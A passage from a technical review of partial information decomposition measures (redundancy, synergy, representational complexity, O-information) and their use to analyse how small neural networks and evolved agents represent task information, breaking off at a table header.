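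The identity property also has the odd consequence that a more detailed task variable can turn shared information into unique information. Rauh and colleagues demonstrate this with a logical "and". A picture shows a cat exactly when the animal and small units are both on. According to the decision-theoretic measure, these two units share 0.311 bits about whether the picture shows a cat, since either unit can rule a cat out by being off. Yet they share no information about class, even though class determines whether the picture shows a cat.

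One could respond by giving up the identity property, but Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved a conflict that does not involve it. They considered three properties of ordinary mutual information:

- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the states of a unit or of the task variable changes nothing.
- If the task variable has two components, the redundancy about both equals the redundancy about one plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known. This is the target chain rule.

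The animal and mixed units show why no measure can have all three properties. Class has two components, kind and size. With kind first, the units share no information about it because the mixed unit carries none. Once kind is known, the animal unit's state is fixed, so the units share no information about size either, and the total is 0 bits. With size first, the units share no information about it because neither carries any. Once size is known, however, each unit alone determines kind, so the total is 1 bit, although the units and the task variable are the same.

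The argument requires only that a unit with no information shares none, that two units with complete information share all of it, and that the order of the components does not matter. Shared exclusions avoids the contradiction by allowing negative values. For these units it gives 0.415 + 0 bits in one order and −0.585 + 1 bits in the other, and both sums equal 0.415 bits.

Matthias and colleagues also strengthened the earlier result by showing that the conflict remains even if the identity property applies only to independent units. They report that researchers still disagree about which properties are essential. A synergy or redundancy value from PID is therefore meaningful only if the measure is named.

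### Representational complexity

With three or more units, the same piece of information may be available in several ways, for example from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 together. PID has a separate part, called an atom, for each possible list of alternatives, and five units already have 7,579 atoms. Ehrlich and colleagues summarise them in a single number. The degree of synergy m of an atom is the size of the smallest group that provides its information. It is 1 for "unit 3, or units 1 and 2" and 2 for "units 1 and 2, or units 3, 4 and 5". Representational complexity C is the average degree of synergy, weighted by the information Π in each atom:

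C = Σ m(α) Π(α) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y)

where α runs over the atoms. For two units this reduces to

C = 1 + Syn / I(X₁,X₂;Y)

C is 1 if all the information is available from single units and n if all of it requires the whole group of n units. C is an average, so identifying a particular class may require more than C units.

Ehrlich and colleagues calculated C with shared exclusions, which they chose because it relies only on basic probability theory. The table compares their values for some simple codes with those the minimum rule would give.

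| Code | C with shared exclusions | C with the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Four detectors, one for each of four classes (one-hot) | 1 | 1.84 |
| Four classes as two binary digits, two identical units per digit | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| 16 classes as four binary digits, one unit per digit | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| Exclusive-or of two units with eight levels each | 1.89 | 2 |
| Parity of three units with eight levels each | 2.83 | 3 |

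A one-hot code scores 1 under the shared-exclusions measure, however many classes there are. For any picture, the one active detector is enough to identify the class, and the inactive ones add no further information. The minimum rule does not capture this because it averages over the classes before comparing the units.

The 16-class code is code (c) from the earlier table, whose difference was zero. Shared exclusions attributes 2.19 of its 4 bits to single units, 1.10 to pairs, 0.54 to groups of three and 0.17 to all four units. The weighted average gives a C of 1.67, although identifying the class takes all four units, which might suggest a C of 4. A measure by which independent units share nothing would give this code a C of 1, because each unit would contribute a separate bit.

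In the exclusive-or code, the task variable depends on whether exactly one of the two units is in the upper half of its range. Neither unit carries any information alone, which suggests a C of 2, but negative redundancy lowers it slightly. With eight levels per unit, the vague report about the units' states is true of 15 of the 64 combinations, and seven of those have the correct value of the task variable. The redundancy is therefore log₂(14/15) = −0.10 bits, which reduces the synergy to 0.90 bits and gives a C of 1.90, slightly above the published 1.89. With on/off units, the same code would score only 1.42, so values of C are hard to compare between networks with different numbers of levels. Negative redundancy also keeps the parity code, which extends the exclusive-or to three units, below its maximum of 3.

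The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. The four detectors are simpler than the pairs of identical binary units when measured by shared exclusions, but more complex when measured by the minimum rule.

### Complexity during training

Ehrlich and colleagues measured C in their quantised networks. The first classified handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and had seven fully connected layers. The researchers limited three successive hidden layers to five units each so that they could calculate every atom. With eight levels per unit, accuracy over 20 training runs averaged 99.9% on the training images and 95.1% on the test images. C fell during training in all three small layers and was lower in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

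The output layer had one unit per digit, and therefore a C of 1, so C might have fallen in the hidden layers simply because they were becoming more like the output. To test this, Ehrlich and colleagues also trained networks to give the digit in binary, a code with a C of 1.46. C in the hidden layers rose briefly after about ten passes through the training data and then fell below 1.46, so their becoming more like the output cannot explain the whole decline.

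The second task was to classify images from CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. The network had three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by fully connected layers. Ehrlich and colleagues analysed two of the fully connected layers, each with five units. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 99.9% on the training images but 68.9% on the test images. C stayed roughly level for the first ten passes, then fell to nearly 1, and was again lower in the later layer.

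These values describe the training images. On the MNIST test images, C was consistently higher towards the end of training. The gap was especially large when the researchers assigned the labels at random, so that the networks could only memorise them. In that case, C peaked at around 200 passes, as training accuracy rose, then fell for the training images but stayed much higher for the test images. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that C might help to study overfitting but draw no firm conclusion. Sampling bias, which creates false synergy, could also raise C for test images.

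The results support the claim that as small classifiers with narrow layers are trained, they need fewer units at a time to represent the classes of their training images. This decline appeared in two architectures, on two data sets and with two output codes. However, both tasks had ten classes, and the layers had only five units because the calculation was not feasible for six. A wider layer has more room for dedicated detectors, but it also has far more groups of units that could hold synergy. The five-unit results do not show which would matter more.

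Whether complexity falls with depth also depends on the measure used. Ehrlich and colleagues compared C with an alternative measure based on conditional entropies and with an estimate of how many dimensions the activations occupy. Both fell during part of training, but neither fell consistently from layer to layer. The dimension estimate ignores the class labels, so it need not agree with C.

A low C does not show that a layer contains detectors. Five units are too few to have a separate detector for each of ten digits, although a unit with eight levels can distinguish several digits by its level. Five identical units would also have a C of 1, since each carries all the information in the group. Ehrlich and colleagues propose a companion measure of this redundancy, the average number of alternatives through which a piece of information is available. It would be 5 for the identical units.

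### From redundancy to specialisation

Because redundant and unique information both have a degree of synergy of 1, C cannot show a change from copied to specialised units. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, looked for such a change by tracking the parts separately. They used restricted Boltzmann machines, which have a visible and a hidden layer, with connections only between the two. The hidden units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the visible layer. These networks are generative, meaning they learn the joint distribution of their data, here MNIST images and their labels.

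Tax and colleagues trained 100 of these networks, each with 20 hidden units. They sampled pairs of hidden units, decomposed each pair's information about the digit with I_min, and averaged the results. To correct for bias, they subtracted the values from shuffled data. Early in training, most of a pair's information was redundant. Later, redundancy declined and unique information became the largest part. Synergy and joint information rose steadily throughout training.

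Two other measurements support this account. The average mutual information between hidden units rose quickly, peaked partway through training and fell almost to zero, so the units first became more alike and then more independent. Every unit gained information about the digit at first. About half then continued to gain it, while the other half lost most of theirs, even though the network's overall error kept falling. Tax and colleagues had no firm explanation for this loss, but suggested that training had got stuck at a poor solution for these units or that the units had come to rely more on synergy.

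The early phase is unlikely to be a product of I_min, which can report redundancy between independent units, because Tax and colleagues report qualitatively identical results with two newer measures, one of them decision-theoretic. The use of pairs is a more serious weakness. A unit counts as having unique information if the one partner sampled with it lacks that information, even if one of the other 18 units is an exact copy. Ehrlich and colleagues add that pairs miss all synergy among three or more units, which their results suggest is important early in training. The growth in unique information therefore shows that typical pairs of units became less alike, but not that each unit had a role of its own.

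Tax and colleagues compared fully trained networks with 20 to 500 hidden units. As network size increased, individual units carried less information, although the error fell from about 20% to about 5%. The share of a group's information that was synergistic peaked at a larger network size for larger groups of units. They concluded that larger networks have more distributed representations and that units in small networks are under pressure to specialise. The synergy result supports this, but the fall in per-unit information could have another cause. A larger network might have more specialised detectors, such as one for sevens with a crossbar, and a unit that responds to only some sevens carries less information about the digit than one that responds to all sevens.

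### Training units to carry unique information

In these studies, nobody knew in advance which units were specialised, so the decompositions could not be checked against a correct answer. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check, because it uses PID as the training goal instead of applying it afterwards. Each unit receives two kinds of input, the data and a context, and combines each kind into a weighted sum. The unit's own output replaces the task variable, and the decomposition shows how much of the information in that output comes only from the data, only from the context, from either, or only from both together. The researchers choose which of these parts each unit should increase, and training adjusts the unit's weights to do so. They used shared exclusions because its values change smoothly with the probabilities,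 so training can follow their gradient.

In one experiment, eight units received images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each of eight possible horizontal bars appeared independently half the time, so each image carried 8 bits. A unit's context was the output of the other seven units, and its goal was to maximise the information that came only from the image. Although the goal did not refer to bars, almost all units came to encode a different bar each over 300 runs, and the joint information approached 8 bits.

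Units carried an average of 0.77 bits of unique information, compared with 1 bit for a unit that perfectly encodes its own bar. Unique information and synergy together came close to 1 bit, so most of the missing information appeared as synergy. Makkeh and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to units that had not fully settled on their bar and to the weak influence of other units on each unit's output.

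The most useful cases in this check are the occasional failures, in which two units encoded the same bar. The duplication was visible in their weights, and the units had low unique information and high redundancy, as they should under a correct measure. Makkeh and colleagues made such failures less common by continually shrinking the image weights during the first half of training, which prolonged the competition for bars before any unit settled on one.

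They also trained ten units to detect digits in MNIST images. Each unit received an image, with the presence or absence of its assigned digit as context, and was trained mainly to increase the redundancy between image and label. Each learned to detect its digit, and together the units identified 89.7% of test images correctly, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The average entropy of a unit's output fell towards the 0.47 bits of a perfect detector.

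These experiments show that shared exclusions can distinguish specialised units from duplicates when the features are independent and there is one unit for each. The bars task is a favourable case, because its features are separate by design and the training goal used the same measure as the analysis. It does not test the harder distinction between code (d) and the animal and small units, where shared exclusions gives identical values.

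## Measures for layers too wide for full decomposition

A full partial information decomposition of five units has 7,579 atoms, and one of six units has more than 7.8 million. The mutual informations between the task variable and groups of units supply only 31 equations for five units and 63 for six, so the redundancy measure must determine nearly all the atoms. Practical networks have layers of hundreds or thousands of units, so researchers either decompose parts of a layer or compute summaries that need far fewer quantities, and each approach loses different information.

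### Sampling and grouping units

The simplest shortcut is to decompose a random sample of the layer's units. Ehrlich and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with four activation levels per unit. They drew five of the ten units in its second layer and computed representational complexity C, the average number of units needed to obtain a piece of information. Over 26 samples in each of 20 training runs, C fell during training but varied widely.

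A sample can make C too low or too high. Suppose the task variable consists of two bits. One unit holds the first bit, and the second bit is the parity of six other units (whether an odd or even number of them are on). No sample of five units contains all six, so in a sample that includes the unit that holds the first bit, single units will appear to provide all the information. The opposite error occurs if a sample includes the small and mixed units but not the animal unit, which provides kind (animal or vehicle) by itself. Averaging over more samples reduces the variance but does not remove either error.

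Ehrlich and colleagues prefer to keep every unit and treat each group of d units as one variable with many states. If C̃ is the complexity calculated from these groups, then

C̃ ≤ C ≤ d · C̃

The reason is easiest to see when no atom is negative. If a piece of information requires m units, these units belong to at most m groups, so at most m groups are needed. Conversely, if m groups provide the information, the d · m units in them also provide it, so at most d · m units are needed. When Ehrlich and colleagues paired the ten units at random, C̃ fell during training much as C had fallen in their five-unit layers.

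These bounds are usually too wide to prove a decline in C. If C̃ falls from 1.6 to 1.2 when units are grouped in pairs, C was between 1.6 and 3.2 before and is between 1.2 and 2.4 now, so it may have risen. C̃ would have to fall by more than half to guarantee that C fell. For 100 units in five groups of 20, a C̃ of 1.1 is compatible with any C from 1.1 to 22. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are impractically loose for large networks.

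### Directed local differences

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Discovering Higher-Order Interactions Through Neural Information Decomposition*, avoid atoms altogether. Their directed local difference of order k compares the average uncertainty about the task variable after reading k − 1 units with the average after reading k:

Δₖ = mean of H(Y|X_B) over all groups B of k − 1 units − mean of H(Y|X_A) over all groups A of k units

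Δₖ is the information that the kth unit adds, on average, when an observer reads the units in random order. It is never negative, and Δ₁ through Δₙ add up to the joint information. For the small and mixed units, Δ₁ is 0 and Δ₂ is 1 bit about kind. For two identical animal units, Δ₁ is 1 bit and Δ₂ is 0.

A layer of 20 units has about a million groups, which is fewer than the number of atoms in a full decomposition of six units. If orders one and two are enough, only 210 groups are needed. However, Δ₁ does not separate redundant from unique information, as Reing and colleagues acknowledge. Their reading of Δ₂ as synergy also fails for the animal and small units, where Δ₂ is 1 bit about class even though each unit holds a separate share of the information.

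Ehrlich and colleagues turned the differences into a complexity measure for comparison with C:

C_R = Σ k Δₖ / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y)

C_R, the measure based on conditional entropies, stayed above C and, unlike C, did not fall consistently from layer to layer. The two measures can be compared theoretically because the local differences Δₖ can be constructed from PID atoms, although Ehrlich and colleagues state that they cannot. H(Y|X_A) equals H(Y) − I(X_A;Y), the term H(Y) cancels in Δₖ, and every I(X_A;Y) is a sum of atoms. Each atom therefore contributes to Δₖ in proportion to the probability that the kth unit drawn at random is the one that makes its information available. C_R is the average number of units an observer must draw at random to obtain a piece of information, whereas C is the number needed by an observer who knows which units to read.

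C and C_R can differ widely when a layer contains a detector. Suppose one of ten units is a perfect animal detector and the other nine carry no information. With the minimum rule, C is 1. An observer who draws units at random needs 5.5 draws on average to find the detector, so C_R is 5.5. If all ten units were animal detectors, C_R would be 1. A high C_R can therefore indicate either synergy or a specialised unit among irrelevant ones, which may be why C_R did not fall with depth.

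### Average redundancy and vulnerability

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, looked for averages over atoms that do not depend on the choice of redundancy measure. An earlier version of the paper called them Shannon invariants. The average degree of redundancy, r̄, is the number of single units that can each provide a typical piece of information. The average degree of vulnerability, v̄, is the number of units that are each indispensable for it:

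r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y)

v̄ = Σ I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y)

where X₋ⱼ stands for all units except unit j. The formula for r̄ works because information that three units each provide alone appears in three of the per-unit informations, so the sum counts it three times. In the same way, I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ) contains everything that would be lost without unit j. The two averages require 2n + 1 mutual informations, or 11 for five units and 201 for 100.

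The average degree of redundancy is the whole-minus-sum difference D in another form, since

D = (1 − r̄) · I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y)

r̄ is below 1 when there is a surplus and above 1 when there is a deficit. If r̄ is below 0.5 and no atom is negative, more than half the information is unavailable from any single unit. For two units, vulnerability adds nothing because r̄ and v̄ always sum to 2, but it can add something for larger groups. The table gives both averages and C_R for some of the earlier examples.

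| Units | Task variable | r̄ | v̄ | C_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and mixed | Kind | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two identical animal units | Kind | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Animal and small | Class | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Shared-bit code (d) | Class | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| One animal detector, nine irrelevant units | Kind | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Animal, small and mixed | Kind | 1 | 0 | 1.67 |

In the last row, r̄ is the same as for a lone detector, but v̄ is 0, so the layer could lose any one unit without losing information about kind. The small and mixed units together act as a backup for the animal unit. None of the three measures distinguishes the animal and small units from code (d), where redundancy and synergy cancel. In a similar four-unit example from Gutknecht and colleagues, two units hold one bit as an exclusive-or and the other two hold copies of a second bit. Both averages are 1 for the whole group, as if each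 unit held separate information. Analysing each pair separately reveals the difference, but only if the researcher knows which units belong together.

Gutknecht and colleagues applied the two averages to the three five-unit layers of Ehrlich and colleagues' digit classifiers. Over ten runs, r̄ rose sharply during the first pass through the training data. By the end of every run, it was higher in the second and third of these layers than in the first, though the order of those two varied. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer and run. C cannot distinguish unique from copied information, but these results suggest copying.

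They also trained networks while silencing one random unit of a layer at every step. This reduced the layer's v̄ about a hundredfold and hardly changed accuracy. Setting a single unit to zero after training lowered test accuracy by an average of 2.8% to 16.9% in ordinary networks and by less than 0.3% in the networks trained with silencing. In the ordinary networks, accuracy also tended to fall more when the zeroed unit contributed more to v̄, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

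The averages are less informative in very wide layers. Gutknecht and colleagues also analysed a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces, with up to 2,048 units per layer and the photograph itself as the task variable. In the version with 128 units in its narrowest layer, v̄ was practically zero in every layer throughout training. They treated the 100,000 training images as the whole population, so the joint information could not exceed 16.6 bits. With so many eight-level units, each image probably produces activity patterns that no other image does, even before training and even if one unit is removed. In that case, v̄ is zero regardless of what the network has learned. The two formulas avoid a full decomposition, but they still require the joint information, which is difficult to measure.

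### O-information

O-information also measures the balance of redundancy and synergy, but it treats the task variable as just another member of the group. For a group Z of n variables, it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z₋ⱼ)]

where Z₋ⱼ is the group without variable j. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. For two units and a task variable, Ω equals −D, so it is −1 bit for the small and mixed units with kind and +1 bit for two identical animal units with kind. It needs only 2n + 1 entropies. Riedl and Rosas list it among the summaries that give the net balance without disentangling the two.

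O-information does not distinguish the task variable from the units, so it can include redundancy unrelated to the task. Suppose that three identical units are on for every left-facing picture, and that direction is unrelated to class. The units carry no information about class, but the O-information of the three units and class is +1 bit because the units duplicate each other. Subtracting the O-information of the units alone, which is also 1 bit, gives the correct answer of 0.

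Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, applied the measure to 20 networks that classify digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 rectified linear units and at least 96% accuracy. They used each unit's summed input before rectification and included the class label in every group. For each group size, they looked for the groups with the highest and lowest Ω. They compared all 38,760 possible groups of six units, then built larger groups by adding one unit at a time to the best group so far.

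Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. Clauw and colleagues suggest that early units detect features common to many digits, such as edges, while later units specialise for the classification. They note that this seems to contradict Amjad and colleagues' conclusion that units in later layers repeat much of the same information. They also reset the networks to their initial weights and trained only the most synergistic units. Accuracy fell less than when they trained only random units or those with the highest per-unit information.

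### Does synergy rise or fall with depth?

Clauw and colleagues' result also appears to conflict with the finding that complexity falls with depth. Low complexity can coexist with high synergy in some groups, but r̄ and O-information both measure a balance of redundancy and synergy, and they moved in opposite directions. The disagreement could come from the measures, the networks or the groups selected.

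The choice of measure can change the result even within one set of networks. In Ehrlich and colleagues' classifiers, C fell with depth but C_R did not. Shared exclusions, the redundancy measure they used for C, cannot fully explain the fall, because r̄ does not depend on any redundancy measure and its higher values in the deeper layers also point to simpler access to the label.

Unlike C and r̄, O-information includes the units' dependence on one another. A group has up to 20 units but only one label, so this dependence could easily outweigh anything related to the label. The first-layer units all receive the same pixels, so correlations among them could produce a positive Ω even if those correlations had little to do with the digit.

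The estimator is another possible cause. Clauw and colleagues used a Gaussian copula, which transforms each variable to a normal distribution and calculates entropies from the correlations between pairs of variables. For the small unit, the mixed unit and kind, this method would give an Ω of 0 instead of −1 bit, because no two of the three variables are correlated. It can detect synergy that comes from adding independent quantities, but not an exclusive-or. Clauw and colleagues do not say whether they treated the label differently. If they entered it as a number from 0 to 9, the estimate depended on the arbitrary order of the digits, with a 4 treated as between a 3 and a 5.

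The networks differed too. Clauw and colleagues measured layers of 20 units with continuous activations on test images, and compared the first three hidden layers. Ehrlich and colleagues measured layers of five units with eight activation levels on training images, and compared the third, fourth and fifth hidden layers. Both findings could be right if synergy rises over the first three layers and falls over the next two.

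Selecting extreme groups is a weaker explanation. Clauw and colleagues selected both the most redundant and the most synergistic groups in every layer, so selection alone would not shift the balance from redundancy to synergy with depth. Selection can still make a layer look more synergistic than it is as a whole, as happens when the small and mixed units are measured without the animal unit.

The conflict most likely comes from the measure, because O-information does not isolate information about the label. This is unproven, since the studies also differ in their networks and groups. Calculating r̄ and v̄ for layers like those of Clauw and colleagues would take only 41 mutual informations per layer. If the units had a limited number of output levels during training, the result would show whether the trend holds under a different measure.

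### Pairs of units, dropout and multiple tasks

Another common shortcut is to decompose pairs of units and average the results, as Tax and colleagues did with randomly sampled pairs. These averages miss synergy among three or more units and can make copied information look unique. Gutknecht and colleagues describe a layer with several subgroups, each holding many copies of a different aspect of the task variable. Pairs drawn from different subgroups would appear specialised, although the layer could lose any one unit without losing information.

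In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) studied how training affects synergy and redundancy in pairs of units. They trained ten networks for each condition, most with two hidden layers of ten units. Their task variable was the joint state of the next layer, not a label. They expressed synergy and redundancy as shares of each pair's information and averaged these shares over the pairs. The figures in the main text use the minimum rule, and Williams and Beer's I_min gave consistent results.

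In the simplest experiments, networks received two bits and learned either to copy the first or to compute their exclusive-or. Proca and colleagues applied dropout, which turns off random units during training, at rates of 0, 10, 30 and 50%. Higher rates significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. However, two input bits have only four possible combinations, so a layer carries at most 2 bits, and ten units can easily hold copies of the same information.

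Copying seems to be only part of the explanation. When Gutknecht and colleagues used single-unit dropout, vulnerability fell greatly, but r̄ rose only moderately, and only in the first of their three layers. Information can also be protected if several different groups of units provide it, even if no single unit does.

Proca and colleagues then disabled units in the trained networks. Removing the units with the highest average synergy did more damage than removing those with the lowest, especially for the exclusive-or. Part of this difference may be trivial, because a unit that never activates has no synergy with any partner, and removing it does no damage. Gutknecht and colleagues add that a unit can have high average pairwise synergy even if the rest of the layer preserves all its information.

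To study more varied tasks, Proca and colleagues trained agents in a simulated three-dimensional environment. The types of barrier around an agent encoded bits, and the exclusive-or of those bits determined whether the reward was in front of the agent or behind it. Synergy rose significantly when agents moved from two barriers to three, although they did not fully master the harder task. Synergy did not rise significantly when the new tasks only increased the distance to the reward.

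In another experiment, recurrent networks, which carry their state from one time step to the next, had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The stimuli arrived through two separate sets of inputs, called modalities. Of the six pairs of tasks, two used the same modality and four used different ones. Networks that alternated between the two tasks during training had significantly higher synergy when the tasks used different modalities. Networks that learned tasks with different modalities one after the other partly forgot the first task and had less synergy. Synergy therefore increased when the tasks required the network to use more sources of information, and learning more tasks was not enough by itself.

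Proca and colleagues' measures cannot distinguish tasks that share overlapping sets of units from tasks that each have their own. The researchers interpret high synergy as a sign of overlap, and expect unique information if each task has separate units. For example, one unit might hold a bit for the first task and another an independent bit for the second, with the next layer receiving both. The minimum rule and I_min each assign this pair 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information, as they do for the animal and small units. A network that learned a second modality using dedicated units could therefore show the same increase in synergy.

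## Representations in evolved agents

Some researchers study networks small enough to measure completely, so they don't need to sample units or average over atoms as they would with wide layers. Each network controls a simulated agent, and a genetic algorithm improves the networks over thousands of generations by copying the better performers and randomly mutating the copies. The researchers can record every unit, every sensor and the full state of the simulated world at each time step. They can also run the agent from every possible starting position. If the agent is deterministic, this gives exact probabilities, so they don't need to correct for sampling. Because they designed the world, they also know which task variables matter.

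### Catching blocks

The usual task goes back to Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, which studied an agent that had evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2013) used a version with blocks of two sizes. The world is a grid 20 squares wide and 20 high, whose left and right edges join. One block at a time falls from the top, moving one square down and one square sideways at each step. The agent sits on the bottom row and can stay still or move one square left or right. It has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. With 20 starting positions, two sizes and two directions, there are 80 different trials.

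The agent has two upward-looking sensors on its left, two on its right and a blind spot two squares wide between them. A small block directly above the blind spot triggers no sensor, and neither does a block that is not above the agent. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns reveal the block's size. Either inner sensor alone means a small block, and the two inner sensors together mean a large one. No single pattern reveals the block's direction, so the agent has to remember what it saw earlier, and the experimenters can look for that memory in its units.

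### Information beyond the sensors

A unit that merely copies a sensor has high mutual information with the world. Marstaller and colleagues did not want to count this as a representation. They compare it to a digital camera, whose internal state matches the scene only because the scene has just come in through the lens. They define representation as the information that the internal states M carry about the environment E for an observer who already knows the sensor states S:

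R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

Suppose an agent has one sensor, which is on exactly when the block is to the agent's left. The block's side and direction are independent, and left and right are equally likely for each. A unit that copies the sensor carries 1 bit about the side, but its R is 0. A unit that is on whenever the block moves right carries 1 bit about direction, and its R is also 1 bit because the sensor carries no information about direction. A third unit is on when the block is on the left or moving right, but not both. By itself, it carries 0 bits about direction, but its R is 1 bit because the unit and the sensor together determine the direction.

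The third unit shows that conditioning on the sensors can add information as well as remove it. In partial information decomposition, R is the unique information in the internal states plus their synergy with the sensors. A unit with a high R is therefore not necessarily a detector, because its activity may carry no information about the world unless it is read together with the sensors. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) reports that the information shared by world, sensors and internal states is mostly negative in such agents. This quantity equals redundancy minus synergy, so synergy mostly exceeds redundancy.

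R also leaves open whether the agent uses the information, a question that a later measure, relay information, tries to answer.

### Markov brains and neural networks

Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of network, artificial neural networks and Markov brains, each with four sensors, ten hidden units and two output units that control movement. In the artificial neural networks, a unit's activation depends on a weighted sum of its inputs. In the Markov brains, all units are on or off, and logic gates with up to four inputs and four outputs set their next states. Evolution could change the wiring of both kinds. In an earlier experiment with fixed layers, R had stayed roughly constant even as the agents improved.

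They described the world with four binary variables: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is to the left or right of the agent, whether it is small or large, and whether it is moving left or right. The first is an odd choice, because if it refers to the same moment as the sensor reading, the sensors determine it completely and its R must be 0.

Each experiment ran 200 times for 10,000 generations with populations of 100. Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 of the 200 runs. No neural network did, although the best made 77 of 80 decisions correctly. R rose during evolution in both kinds of agent but reached higher values in Markov brains. At the end of the runs, the rank correlation between fitness and R was 0.55 among the Markov brains and a nonsignificant −0.10 among the neural networks. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that it is harder to store the state of the world in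 units limited to weighted sums.

The way R was measured may explain part of this difference. Before computing R, Marstaller and colleagues converted each neural unit's activation to on or off, with a threshold of zero. Using only two bins may make the R of the neural networks too low. They argue that binning cannot bias R because the corrections for bin width cancel out, but this is true only when the bins are very narrow. The conversion loses no information in Markov brains, because their units are already binary.

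Other measurements support the claim that the Markov brains came to rely on memory. As they evolved, the information that their sensors carried about the next movement rose at first and then fell, while the entropy of their movements stayed fairly constant. Their behaviour therefore came to depend less on what they were currently sensing. In the neural networks, this information increased slightly.

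Marstaller and colleagues also compared the internal states with earlier states of the world. In both kinds of network, R rose as the delay increased from zero to two steps, then fell at three. They suggest that the agents need two steps to process what they sense, as it takes at least that long to tell which way a block is moving. But a block's size and direction do not change during a trial, so information about them is the same at every delay. The increase can come only from the two variables that do change. One of these is whether any sensor is on, and the current sensors determine its present value but not its past values. The peak at two steps is evidence of some memory, but not of memory for the block's size and direction, which the agent has to judge.

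### The evidence for synergy

Marstaller and colleagues call the four variables concepts, and conclude that concepts are most often "distributed over several neurons and represent synergistically". To test this for a concept Eᵢ, one would compute the whole-minus-sum difference with the sensors known:

I(Eᵢ;M|S) − Σⱼ I(Eᵢ;Mⱼ|S)

where Mⱼ is a single unit. The paper reports the per-unit terms for six units of one perfect Markov brain, and follows them through its evolution. Some units mainly carried information about one concept and others about several, and the amounts changed over the generations. These values show that concepts were spread over several units in that one brain.

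The results do not show synergy, because the paper gives no joint information for any single concept. It says that a pair of units can represent more than the sum of what each represents alone, and that finding the best combination for each concept would require a search over all partitions of the network. The data needed to compare joint and individual information were available, but without that comparison, "synergistically" is a conjecture.

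The study includes a whole-minus-sum difference for the network's activity over time. This is the information the whole network's state carries about its next state, minus the sum of the information each unit carries about its own next state. The difference increased during evolution in both kinds of network. However, it can be large without any synergy. If two independent random units swap their states at every step, the pair carries 2 bits about its next state and each unit carries 0 bits about its own. The difference is 2 bits, even though each unit's state alone predicts the other's next state. The measure also does not refer to any concept.

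The wiring of the perfect Markov brain is more suggestive. Marstaller and colleagues translated its gates into logical rules, and one hidden unit's next state depended on seven units and sensors, including itself. Another, unit 12, switched on if sensor 1 and unit 7 were both off, or if exactly one of sensor 3 and unit 7 was on. The second condition is an exclusive-or, the operation behind the synergy of the small and mixed units, so evolution can produce circuits that use this operation. But this exclusive-or combines a sensor with a unit to set another unit, and nothing in the rule links it to the size or direction of a block.

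### Smeared representations

Hintze and colleagues compared how three architectures distribute concepts over their units. They evolved Markov brains; simple recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back in as inputs; and long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which add gates to control what they store. The world was now 16 squares wide and 32 high, which gave 64 trials. They evolved 400 populations of each architecture for 10,000 generations. Perfect agents emerged in 154 populations of Markov brains, 130 of simple recurrent networks and 64 of LSTMs, and most of the analysis used only these agents.

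"Specialised and Distributed Representations in Neural Networks, Measured by Mutual Information" uses a table for each agent, with a row for each of three concepts (size, direction and location) and a column for each of ten hidden units. Each entry is the unit's R for that concept. In Markov brains, a few units held most of the information about a concept, and they often came to represent it early in evolution. In recurrent networks, nearly all units carried some information about direction. LSTMs were in between, and their units kept changing in how strongly they represented each concept.

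To put numbers on this, Hintze and colleagues defined two scores for what they call smearedness. Both add up the overlap between pairs of entries, where the overlap is the smaller of the two values. Their example is a unit with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size, shown here as unit A next to an invented unit B:

| Concept | Unit A (bits) | Unit B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
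| Direction | 0.2 | 0 |
| Location | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Size | 0.3 | 0 |

Within unit A, direction and location overlap by 0.2, direction and size by 0.2, and location and size by 0.3, so the unit scores 0.7. Unit B scores 0 because it carries information about only one concept. The other score compares units instead of concepts. Units A and B overlap by 0 for direction, 0.5 for location and 0 for size, so the score for this pair is 0.5.

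The paper's names for the two scores are inconsistent. Its text uses S_C for the mixing of several concepts in one unit, and S_N for the spread of one concept over several units. Its formula for S_N is

S_N = Σᵢ Σ_{j>k} min(M_ji, M_ki)

where M is now the table, i runs over the units, and j and k run over the concepts. This formula compares concepts within a unit, which the text calls S_C. The formula for S_C compares units within a concept, which the text calls S_N. The labels are therefore swapped. This does not affect the main result, because Markov brains had the lowest average and recurrent networks the highest on both scores.

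A more serious limitation is that smearedness cannot detect synergy, because it depends only on per-unit values, which do not capture synergistic information. The table shows three ways two units can hold 1 bit about a concept that the sensors do not reveal.

| Code | Per-unit information (bits) | Joint information (bits) | Smearedness across units |
|---|---|---|---|
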